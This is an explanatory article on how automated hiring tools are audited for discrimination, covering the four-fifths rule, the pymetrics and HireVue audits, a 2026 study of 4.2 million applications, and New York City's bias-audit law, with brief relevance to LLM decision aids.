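# What audits of automated hiring tools teach about overseeing LLM decision aids

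## How automated hiring tools work and how discrimination in them is measured

An automated hiring tool is software that scores, ranks, classifies or rejects job applicants. Online job boards spread in the 1990s and made applying so easy that many employers received more applications than their recruiters could read, so they began using software for part of the sorting. Today's tools range from a web form that rejects anyone without a driving licence to a statistical model that rates a recorded interview. Lawmakers, employers and vendors (the companies that build or sell the tools) have tried three safeguards against unfair rejection: audits that compare outcomes across groups, a right for applicants to opt out, and review by a human. More recently, people have begun to consult large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text models behind chatbots, when making decisions about other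 people. An LLM that supplies a summary, score or recommendation for such a decision is an LLM decision aid. How well the safeguards have worked in hiring is also relevant to these aids.

### One application, from advert to interview

In *Help Wanted*, a study for the civil-rights technology group Upturn, Rieke and Bogen (2018) described hiring as a series of small decisions that ends in an offer or a rejection. Someone who wants a customer-service job at a large company, for example, would go through a series of these decisions.

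Filtering begins before anyone applies. Advertising platforms and job boards predict who is likely to respond to a vacancy and show it to those people, so some qualified jobseekers never learn that the job exists. These jobseekers do not appear in the employer's records, which makes it harder to count who lost out.

Suppose our jobseeker does see the advert and applies. A form or chatbot then asks knockout questions, which have a required answer, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence or two years' experience. Any other answer can end the application within seconds. A person at the company chose the requirements, but nobody needs to look at the applicant.

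Software next screens the résumé. The simplest scanners search for keywords. Others compare the résumé with those of people who did well in the job before, and the similarities they find can be irrelevant to the work. Rieke and Bogen describe a screening company whose model treated the name "Jared" and high-school lacrosse as strong signs of success. A low score can end an application in two ways. The employer may set a cut-off and reject everyone below it, or the software may only rank applicants, placing ours 400th when the recruiter opens only the first 50 résumés. In the second case the software hasn't formally rejected anyone, though the applicant could hardly tell the difference.

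Applicants who get past the résumé stage may have to take an assessment. Some play short games, and a model uses the results to estimate their traits or measure how closely they resemble the company's current employees. Others record answers to set questions on video, and a model rates their words, tone and sometimes facial expressions. In April 2019, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues looked at the websites of 18 assessment vendors for *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019). Eleven vendors offered questionnaires, six offered video analysis and six offered games; some offered more than one.

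A recruiter may not see an application until this stage, when it arrives with a score or rank attached. Rieke and Bogen warned that such rankings can exaggerate trivial differences between similar candidates. The few remaining candidates then go on to an interview. Rieke and Bogen concluded that, across the whole hiring process, predictive tools rarely make the decision to hire but "often automate rejections". Recruiters therefore focus mostly on the people the software let through, and a recruiter who reads only those files has little chance of noticing whom it wrongly rejected.

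### Tools built for one job, and general models steered by a prompt

Most of the evidence on automated hiring concerns tools that a vendor trained for a particular job or type of job. In a common version, the employer picks employees it considers successful, the vendor collects data on them, and a model fitted to those data scores applicants. Eight of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues studied built at least some assessments from the employer's own data.

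The weak point in these tools is how the employer defines success. If past performance reviews favoured men, a model that predicts those reviews accurately will favour men too. Deleting sex and race from the data does not fix this, because other variables act as proxies for them. Rieke and Bogen describe an employer that wanted staff who would stay and found that the best predictor was distance from work, which also correlated strongly with race.

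An LLM decision aid needs no such training. A recruiter or vendor writes an instruction (the prompt) and adds the job description and a résumé, and the model returns a summary, a score or advice. An auditor may have no group of model employees or fixed formula to inspect. A new version of the model can change how applicants fare, and so can rewording the prompt, which a recruiter can do in a minute. This makes it harder to define what an auditor should audit.

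It is hard to establish how widely employers use purpose-built hiring tools or LLM decision aids, and the evidence below doesn't provide a usage rate for either. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 count of more than 250 AI products for human resources, but this counts the products on sale, not the employers who had bought them or the applicants they screened. The same paper describes LLMs as a coming influence on hiring. In September 2026, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) described rapid adoption of AI at work, with many people applying for jobs through AI screeners.

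### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law on job discrimination rests mainly on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of claim under it. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats people differently because of their group, for instance by telling a vendor to score women lower. In disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral selects one protected group at a much lower rate than another. US guidelines also call this adverse impact.

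The second idea, disparate impact, comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibited them even without proof that the employer intended to discriminate. Most disputes about hiring software concern disparate impact, because a model can disadvantage a group even if no one at the vendor or the employer intends it.

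An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

In *Select Issues* (2023), its non-binding guidance on hiring software, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, took the view that an employer may be liable for a discriminatory tool even if an outside vendor designed it and wrongly assured the employer that it was fair. The agency added that vendors often produce several comparably accurate models during development, and that failing to adopt a less discriminatory one could itself create liability.

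### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure of discrimination is the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate.

Say 100 men and 100 women apply, and a résumé screen advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 40% / 50% = 0.8.

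Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of disparate impact, so this screen just passes. If it had advanced one fewer woman, its ratio would have been 0.78 and it would have failed.

The rule dates from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers on them, describes the threshold as a rule of thumb that is "not intended as a legal definition". It is meant to direct investigators to serious gaps. A ratio of 0.7 does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify the practice or the gap may be due to chance in a small sample. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 may still have discriminated unlawfully.

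Small samples can produce large gaps by chance, which is one reason US guidance also considers statistical significance. A significance test gives the probability that a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if the tool treated both groups alike. By convention, a probability under 5% counts as significant. For the 200 applicants above, a standard test puts it at about 16%, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. If there were ten times as many applicants, and 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women advanced, the impact ratio would still be exactly 0.8, because it depends only on the two groups' selection rates, but the probability would fall below one in 10,000.

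The agencies gave examples of the two measures conflicting in each direction. If an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the women's ratio is 0.67, well under the threshold, but the agencies would not infer anything from only four hires. In the other example, an employer bans applicants with an arrest record, which on the agencies' illustrative figures would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, and the ratio is about 0.94, above the threshold, because the impact ratio stays close to 1 almost regardless of who fails when nearly everyone passes a screen. The agencies would still treat the ban as having an adverse impact, since Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded and the figures come from a very large sample.

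The agencies kept the ratio rather than rely on significance alone because, in a small sample, even a large, real difference will often miss the 5% mark. Under the codified text of the Guidelines, EEOC (2024), a smaller gap can therefore count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not significant.

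An audit's result also depends on which part of the hiring process it measures. Under the Guidelines, enforcement agencies look first at the total selection process and ordinarily leave the separate steps alone if the total shows no adverse impact. Impact ratios multiply across successive steps. If women have an impact ratio of 0.9 against men at the knockout questions, at the résumé screen and again at the video assessment, each step passes the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is about 0.73, which fails it. A later step that favours a group can also hide the effect of an earlier one that excluded many of its members. An audit of one tool and an audit of the whole process can therefore reach different results and both be correct.

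The count of applicants can also leave people out. Under the agencies' questions and answers, a person who withdraws voluntarily is not counted, so someone who abandons the application at the video assessment would not lower their group's selection rate. The Guidelines partly address this by allowing a smaller difference in selection rates to count as adverse impact when the employer's own conduct has discouraged a group from applying.

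### The federal government's change of position in 2026

In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that declares the Guidelines behind the four-fifths rule unconstitutional. Its central argument is that almost every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability for the numbers alone will make decisions by race to fix the numbers. Under the opinion's reading, disparate impact should lead to liability only where it indicates a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer would need only to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion does not address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute.

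Former leaders of the EEOC have disputed this. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that decades of Supreme Court decisions allow the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact to operate together, and that the Justice Department relied on a concurrence that no other justice joined, written by Justice Scalia. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC, holds that the right question for any screening device is still "does it actually measure what the job requires?" This is a much stricter test than whether the device is rational. A model that favours lacrosse players might pass a very lenient rationality test, because playing lacrosse did correlate with something the employer valued.

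Other agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its own interpretive portions of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Applicants could still sue after rescission because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, but federal enforcement is likely to be much weaker. Outside federal law, New York City's audit law also uses impact ratios.

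### Three safeguards and what each assumes

A bias audit compares a tool's outcomes across groups, typically using selection rates and impact ratios. New York City requires one every year from an independent auditor. The assumption is that the audited figures describe the tool as employers use it on real applicants, and that someone with the power to change the tool will respond to a bad figure. Today's applicant may learn very little from an audit of last year's version or of another employer's applicants, even if the audit is accurate.

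An opt-out is an applicant's right to refuse automated assessment or to ask for another process. It works only if applicants know about the tool before it affects them and the other process offers a comparable chance of getting the job. Both conditions are hard to meet early in the hiring process. For example, people who were never shown a job advert are unlikely to know that a platform's tool excluded them, so they can't opt out of it.

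Human review, often called having a human in the loop, puts a person between the tool's output and the decision. It depends on that person being able to recognise and overrule a wrong output. It can fail through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Rieke and Bogen use the term for people who "give undue weight to the information coming through their monitors", and they thought recruiters could defer to precise-looking scores more than even the vendor intended. Experimenters have since measured how far people follow such advice.

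Nominal review is a different failure, in which human review exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome because the reviewer lacks time, information, authority or attention. It stems more from how the review is set up than from anyone's judgement. A recruiter with four hours to review 300 scored applications has 48 seconds for each. Even a recruiter who is very sceptical of the scores may approve nearly all of them, because 48 seconds is not long enough to find the evidence against one.

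## Pymetrics: two studies of one hiring tool, with different answers

A bias audit helps applicants only if its figures describe the tool as employers use it. The vendor pymetrics is an unusually good test case because two groups of outside researchers have studied its tool in different ways and reached different findings, both of which are probably right. In 2020, computer scientists at Northeastern University inspected the vendor's code and found that its fairness checks worked as promised. In May 2026, another group published an analysis of the tool's recommendations on about 4.2 million real applications and found dozens of jobs where the tool had a disparate impact on Black or Asian applicants.

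### How the games become a recommendation

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) argued that recruiters who read résumés are biased, often unconsciously, against women, minorities and older workers. The company's alternative is a set of 12 or 16 short online games that can't be won or lost. Software records how a person plays and uses this to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability.

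According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), at least 50 of an employer's current staff in the role play the games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. Applicants then play, and the model scores each one from 0 to 1 on how closely they resemble the staff. A score above 0.5 produces the label "recommend", and a lower one "do not recommend". The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which staff to use as examples.

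On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The employer still decided whom to interview, but a position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at people the tool had not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

### The 2020 audit of the code

Pymetrics promised to release only models that passed the four-fifths rule for sex and race. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe how the Northeastern team checked that promise. They call the check a cooperative audit because outsiders did the work with the company's consent and access to its internal material.

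Pymetrics paid for the audit. To protect the auditors' independence, it paid the university through a grant, in full, before the team delivered its findings. The auditors could publish whatever they found after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems. Wilson posted the contract, the budget and a non-compete agreement on the page *Algorithm Audits*. The 2021 paper has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, but the auditors alone wrote the original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. They removed one section from that report at the company's request.

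The team received the source code in eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template, six came from recent client projects, and the last held a complete project with its data. The auditors didn't tell pymetrics which tests they would run. They asked five questions:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company's documents describe? It did, for men and women and for five racial and ethnic categories.
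- Do the models use sex or race as an input? They did not. Pymetrics used this information only to test finished models.
- Could a client get a biased model released by supplying rigged training data, for instance by having one employee play the games 50 times and inventing 50 people? The auditors tried to do this and failed. The code either corrected the bias or refused to produce a model.
- Could pymetrics's own staff release an unfair model by mistake or on purpose? Nothing in the software prevented it. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable.
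- Does the preparation of the data distort the fairness test? When a player skips part of a game, the software fills the gap with the median value. Some racial groups had more gaps than others, but the model that the auditors examined still passed when they filled the gaps by other methods.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, within stated limits. They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, a limit Wilson repeated to HR Brew for *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a 2021 Brookings policy paper, praised the audit's depth but noted that it disclosed no specific bias statistics for finalised models, so readers learned that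 a bias check existed and worked, but not by how much the models in use had passed it.

The most important limit here is that the people on whom pymetrics tested its models may not resemble those who later apply for a particular job at a particular company. Before releasing a model, the company ran it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their race and sex. Pymetrics selected them so that each protected group made up an equal share. This gives the test enough people from small groups to estimate their selection rates precisely, but it does not make the bias group representative of applicants.

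Wilson and colleagues recognised the problem but could not settle it. They took some reassurance from the variety of the company's data, which included players in 191 countries and models for 16 of the 23 major occupational groups. They also cited a second safeguard, Pymetrics' statement that it rechecked models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. The audit confirmed the test done before release but did not cover these rechecks, so the auditors had only the company's word for them.

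### Four million applications, one position at a time

The 2026 study looked at what happened after release. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not veto it. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

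The researchers first pooled all their data and found that the tool had recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black impact ratio is therefore 52.5 / 58.3, or about 0.90, which is above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. Pymetrics's own researchers had reported a similar result in an earlier paper, also using aggregate figures.

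The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if it failed the four-fifths rule for that group and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio, against White applicants | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
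| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions with enough race data to test, not a share of all 1,746. Hundreds of significance tests at the 5% level should be expected to produce a number of false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard method that here limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results to 5%. Without the correction, 136 positions would count. The researchers suggest that this larger figure may matter just as much to an enforcement agency, which can choose which employers to investigate.

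Press reports have often confused the rows of this table. For example, the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, in Fortune, refers to over 25% of Black applicants, but the article correctly gives the figure as a share of applications. The share of applicants is higher, at 30.7%, because it counts everyone who applied to at least one affected position.

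Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the affected positions, so 11,513 missing recommendations means the tool's recommendation rate for them was about 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group. For Asian applicants, the same calculation gives a gap of about 25 points.

The researchers also checked some of the combinations that the 2020 audit had left out. Black women submitted 43.8% of their applications to positions that had an adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase is probably mechanical, because splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise the selection rate of the most selected group, and the test compares every other group with that one. The researchers found much less adverse impact by sex alone, with 17 positions having an adverse impact on women and one on men.

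### How pooling hides a gap

The US guidelines are meant for judging how one employer fills one kind of job. Bommasani and colleagues argue that merging 156 employers into one figure is therefore an improper, or at least an incomplete, way to apply the four-fifths rule. Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead authors, gave an illustration in an interview with Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*: a model might over-select one group for warehouse jobs and under-select it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, and 100 applicants from each group for each job, it could look like this:

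| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lower group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80% | 50% | 0.63 (White) |
| Finance jobs | 30% | 60% | 0.50 (Black) |
| Both together | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

The model for each job fails the four-fifths rule badly, but the pooled figures are equal. A Black applicant whom the finance model rejected doesn't benefit when the warehouse model selects other Black applicants at a higher rate.

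Bana told Smith that the team had found roughly this pattern, but the paper's figures suggest a less symmetrical one. Only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions can't have been common. Positions with little or no gap probably raised the pooled ratio more than opposite gaps did. Suppose a vendor screens for four positions, each with the same number of Black and White applicants. In three of them it advances 60% of both groups, and in the fourth it advances 60% of White applicants and 36% of Black applicants. The fourth has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the pooled rates are 60% and 54%, which gives 0.9. This is close to the real case, in which about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to the affected positions and the pooled ratio was 0.90.

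Less drastic pooling also hides the problem. When the researchers averaged the impact ratios of positions within each type of occupation, the average fell below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants to architecture and engineering jobs. The average over all positions was 0.84 for Black applicants. An auditor has to count the positions that fail, because nearly all of these averages pass.

A good argument for pooling is that single positions often have few applicants. If a tool advances 18 of 30 White applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.67, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. An auditor who tests every position separately will miss many real gaps of this size. A sensible compromise would be to publish the pooled figure along with the number of positions that fail and the number too small to test. New York City's rules, by contrast,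 appear to let auditors merge data across positions and employers.

### Why a model can pass before release and fail afterwards

Pooling explains why the 2026 results differ from the company's own aggregate figures, but not why they differ from the Northeastern audit, since pymetrics tested each model separately before release. The results more likely differ from the audit because the pre-release test and the later analysis covered different people.

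Suppose a model advances 50% of the Black players in the bias group and 55% of the White players, a ratio of 0.91. A bank then uses it to fill a graduate job. The Black and White graduates who apply differ from the players in the bias group in education, age and experience with online tests, and the model advances 52% of the Black applicants and 70% of the White ones. The ratio is now 0.74, even though the code worked correctly both times. The same model can also serve several positions, each with its own applicants. The dataset has 555 models for 1,746 positions, so a model that passed one test before release was often used on several later pools of applicants.

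Other differences may have contributed. Pymetrics searched through many combinations of game measurements for a model that was both predictive and fair, and judged fairness on the same bias group each time. This favours models that happen to do well on that group, and a model that passes at 0.81 would fail on other people if it did even slightly worse. The auditors also excluded models that pymetrics had customised for a client, and their conclusions applied only to the company's practice in summer 2020, while the records cover four years.

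The rechecks on real applicants should have caught many of these failures. How often they did is unclear, because the published figures do not separate positions where pymetrics noticed a problem and replaced the model from those where nobody noticed. If the company found and fixed the problems in most of the 82 positions within weeks, its safeguards worked much better than the headline results suggest.

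Neither study shows why the gaps arose. The games collect no names, and the models do not use race. Bana told Smith her guess was that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game involves popping balloons to measure tolerance for risk, and Bana noted that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. She also suspects that pymetrics trained its models on a group of employees that was not very diverse. Wilson and colleagues had already found evidence consistent with the proxy explanation. They compared how racial groups played on each measurement, and between 17% and 33% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, depending on the statistical test.

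### What the 2026 figures leave open

About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers expect their results to be underestimates because they could not test positions where few people reported their race or count affected applicants who didn't report theirs. That is right for the totals, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if people who report their race perform differently in the games from people who don't.

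More than half of the applicants gave no country, and about two-thirds of those who did lived outside the United States. The four-fifths rule is still a useful yardstick for jobs abroad, but an employer who fails it may not have broken any law that applies there.

Neither study tested job performance. This is the biggest omission, because without it readers cannot tell from the figures whether an employer could defend a model with a disparate impact as job-related. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well the people hired did their jobs, and could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model at similar cost. The findings are therefore good grounds for investigating each of the 82 positions, but they don't prove any violations.

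The researchers also never saw whom employers hired. They assumed that "do not recommend" meant rejection, which is plausible when thousands apply but less so when few do. They cite research in which employers with fewer applications shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the applicants whom software had ranked in the bottom half.

### Rejection by every employer at once

Disparate impact concerns groups, but the second half of the 2026 study is about individuals who apply to several employers that use the same vendor's software. The researchers define systemic rejection as the tool recommending someone for none of the positions they applied to.

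Some people will fail at every position by chance, even if each decision is independent, so the researchers needed a baseline. They took the positions each person had applied to and calculated how often randomly chosen applicants, a different one for each position, would all fail. As a rough guide, if 42% of applicants fail at each of four positions and the outcomes are independent, about 3% of people will fail at all four. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions failed at all of them. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications.

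The paper's abstract instead highlights that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected by all of them. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this is about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000 people. The analysis excludes the 84% of applicants who applied to only one position.

The tool's design helps explain repeated rejection. Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a person who played badly once carried that result to every other client during that time. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, which made the second score identical to the first. But few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most of the excess in repeated rejection must come from separate models that weigh the same game results in similar ways.

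To see whether ordinary hiring produces the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues used data from a large experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which applications got a reply. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name and key characteristics as one applicant. The rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The researchers conclude that the excess may be a distinctive feature of screening through one vendor.

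This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which left employers no strong or weak candidates to agree about. Real applicants differ in quality, and careful human recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak ones. Some of the excess in the pymetrics data could reflect such agreement. The researchers acknowledge that, without a measure of applicants' quality, they can't say whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. A fairer baseline would come from following real applicants across employers that use different vendors, but no such dataset seems to be available.

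Because the models always give the same score for the same gameplay, pymetrics could run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so none was rejected by every model. The researchers then limited each applicant to a more realistic set of jobs, those that shared applicants with the jobs the person had actually chosen. An applicant would need to try 25 of these to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, ten would be enough.

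Even a careful bias audit of one employer would miss this pattern, which appears only when someone links the same person's applications across employers. Often only the vendor has the records to do that. Discrimination law also offers limited help, because the people rejected everywhere may not all belong to one protected group, but *Mobley v. Workday* is now testing how far applicants can challenge one vendor's tool across many employers.

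### HireVue's audit and how the company publicised it

HireVue, which sells software that scores recorded interviews, also paid for an outside audit in 2020, by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the software's use in ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The consultants interviewed HireVue staff, a client and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and they reviewed the company's documents. According to Brookings, they did not independently analyse HireVue's data or evaluate its models directly, unlike the Northeastern team at pymetrics.

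ORCAA acknowledged these limits, writing that the audit was not comprehensive and that the case it had examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In a press release the following month, HireVue (2021) called the same case "a representative use case" and quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Brookings concluded that the company had misrepresented the audit. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) reported HireVue's defence that it had made the report public, that the press release specified the scenario, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use. None of these replies justifies the word "representative". Access to the report was also restricted, since readers had to sign a legal agreement first, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need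 to succeed*.

The audit led to at least one change for applicants. HireVue's software referred about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they had too little content to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the referral rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, and the gap in referral rates closed. ORCAA does not report whether the candidates fared better with the algorithm than with the human reviewer, which is what would have mattered to them. It also accepted HireVue's word that the company had made the changes.

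Brookings drew attention to who does the audits. A consultancy that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to please them, while academics have other income, and in these two cases the academics did the more thorough audit. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the incentive is clear. It also applies to researchers whom vendors don't pay, because a vendor that dislikes their results can stop sharing data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to share data, and they recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Fortune asked it to comment on the study.

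## What New York City's published bias audits measure

Pymetrics and HireVue volunteered for their 2020 audits and agreed on the scope with their auditors. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have any covered tool independently audited within the year before they use it and to publish a summary of the results. The city also specifies which figures the summary must include, so outsiders can compare one employer's audit with another's. But it leaves the choice of data largely to employers and their auditors, and that choice is the source of most of the problems researchers have found in the published audits.

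### The required figures

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives one calculation for tools that select applicants and another for tools that score them. A selection tool chooses which applicants advance or assigns them to categories. For these tools, the auditor calculates impact ratios as under the federal guidelines. A scoring tool only gives each applicant a score, so the auditor replaces the selection rate in the impact ratio with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group's members who score above the median for all applicants.

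Auditors make these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, a full set has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 impact ratios. The law does not require comparisons by age or disability. Along with the ratios, the employer must publish each group's size and rate, the source of the data, and the number of people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown.

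Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's answers to common questions, confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. In the city's example of a scoring tool, 12 of 16 Hispanic men score above the median but only 3 of 12 Asian women do, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. An employer with this result could publish it and keep using the tool. Discrimination law would still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite the published results, but Local Law 144 relies on publicity to bring about change.

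An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a single result can change a small group's ratio a lot. In the city's example of a selection tool, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, which gives them a ratio of 0.79; one more success would have raised it to 0.90. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that the exemption drops some of the groups the law is meant to protect. Native American, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander residents make up only about 0.3% of New York's population in the census figures they cite. The harm is limited because the employer must still publish the excluded group's size and rate, so a reader can work out the ratio. Still, a minimum number of applicants would be a better test than a percentage. In a pool of 100,000 applicants,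 a group of 1,900 could be left out, even though the city's whole scoring example has only 168 people of known sex.

### Equal above the median, unequal at the top

The scoring metric has a more serious weakness. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so the share of a group above the median may have little to do with its members' chances. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and the employer interviews the top tenth:

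| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Score in the top tenth | 72 (14.4%) | 28 (5.6%) | 0.39 |

The audit would report a perfect 1.00, even though members of group B are less than half as likely as members of group A to get an interview. The figures in the table follow from ordinary bell curves if both groups average 50 points and group A's scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 12 compared with 8 for group B.

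Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Local Law 144* before the law took full effect. They work for Holistic AI, a firm that carries out such audits, and they tested the metric on a recruitment company's scores for 77,460 candidates. The company had ten models and used a cut-off of 50 points out of 100. The researchers calculated 20 sets of impact ratios, by sex and by ethnicity for each model, first at the median score and then at the company's actual cut-off.

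In 16 of the 20 sets, both methods agreed on which groups fell below 0.8. In three, a group fell below 0.8 at the cut-off but not at the median. In the clearest case, applicants of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off; in another, the difference was trivial (0.80 against 0.79). In the remaining set, the ratio for Asian applicants was just under 0.8 at the median but 0.91 at the cut-off. The metric therefore worked reasonably well for this company, probably because its cut-off was near the middle of the range. The errors should be larger for an employer that takes only the top tenth.

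Filippi and colleagues recommend calculating the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses, if the auditor knows it. Otherwise, they suggest averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.8. The city had improved on its first draft, which compared groups' average scores. That method would have shown no ratio under 0.8 in any of the three sets where using the median hid a gap.

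### What 116 audits reported

For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), six researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits because a report can cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered tools from 22 vendors.

Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not from comparing men with women. The researchers also treated the results by sex, by race and by race and sex combined as separate sets, and 23% of the sets included a low ratio. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern in which groups did badly.

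An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, found a much more reassuring result: 96% of 386 impact ratios across 13 reports exceeded 0.8. Most of the difference arises because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while the 53% is the share of audits with at least one ratio below 0.8. If each of 23 ratios in an audit had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96²³ = 0.61). This is only a rough check, because ratios within an audit are not independent and many audits report fewer than 23, but it shows that both findings can be right.

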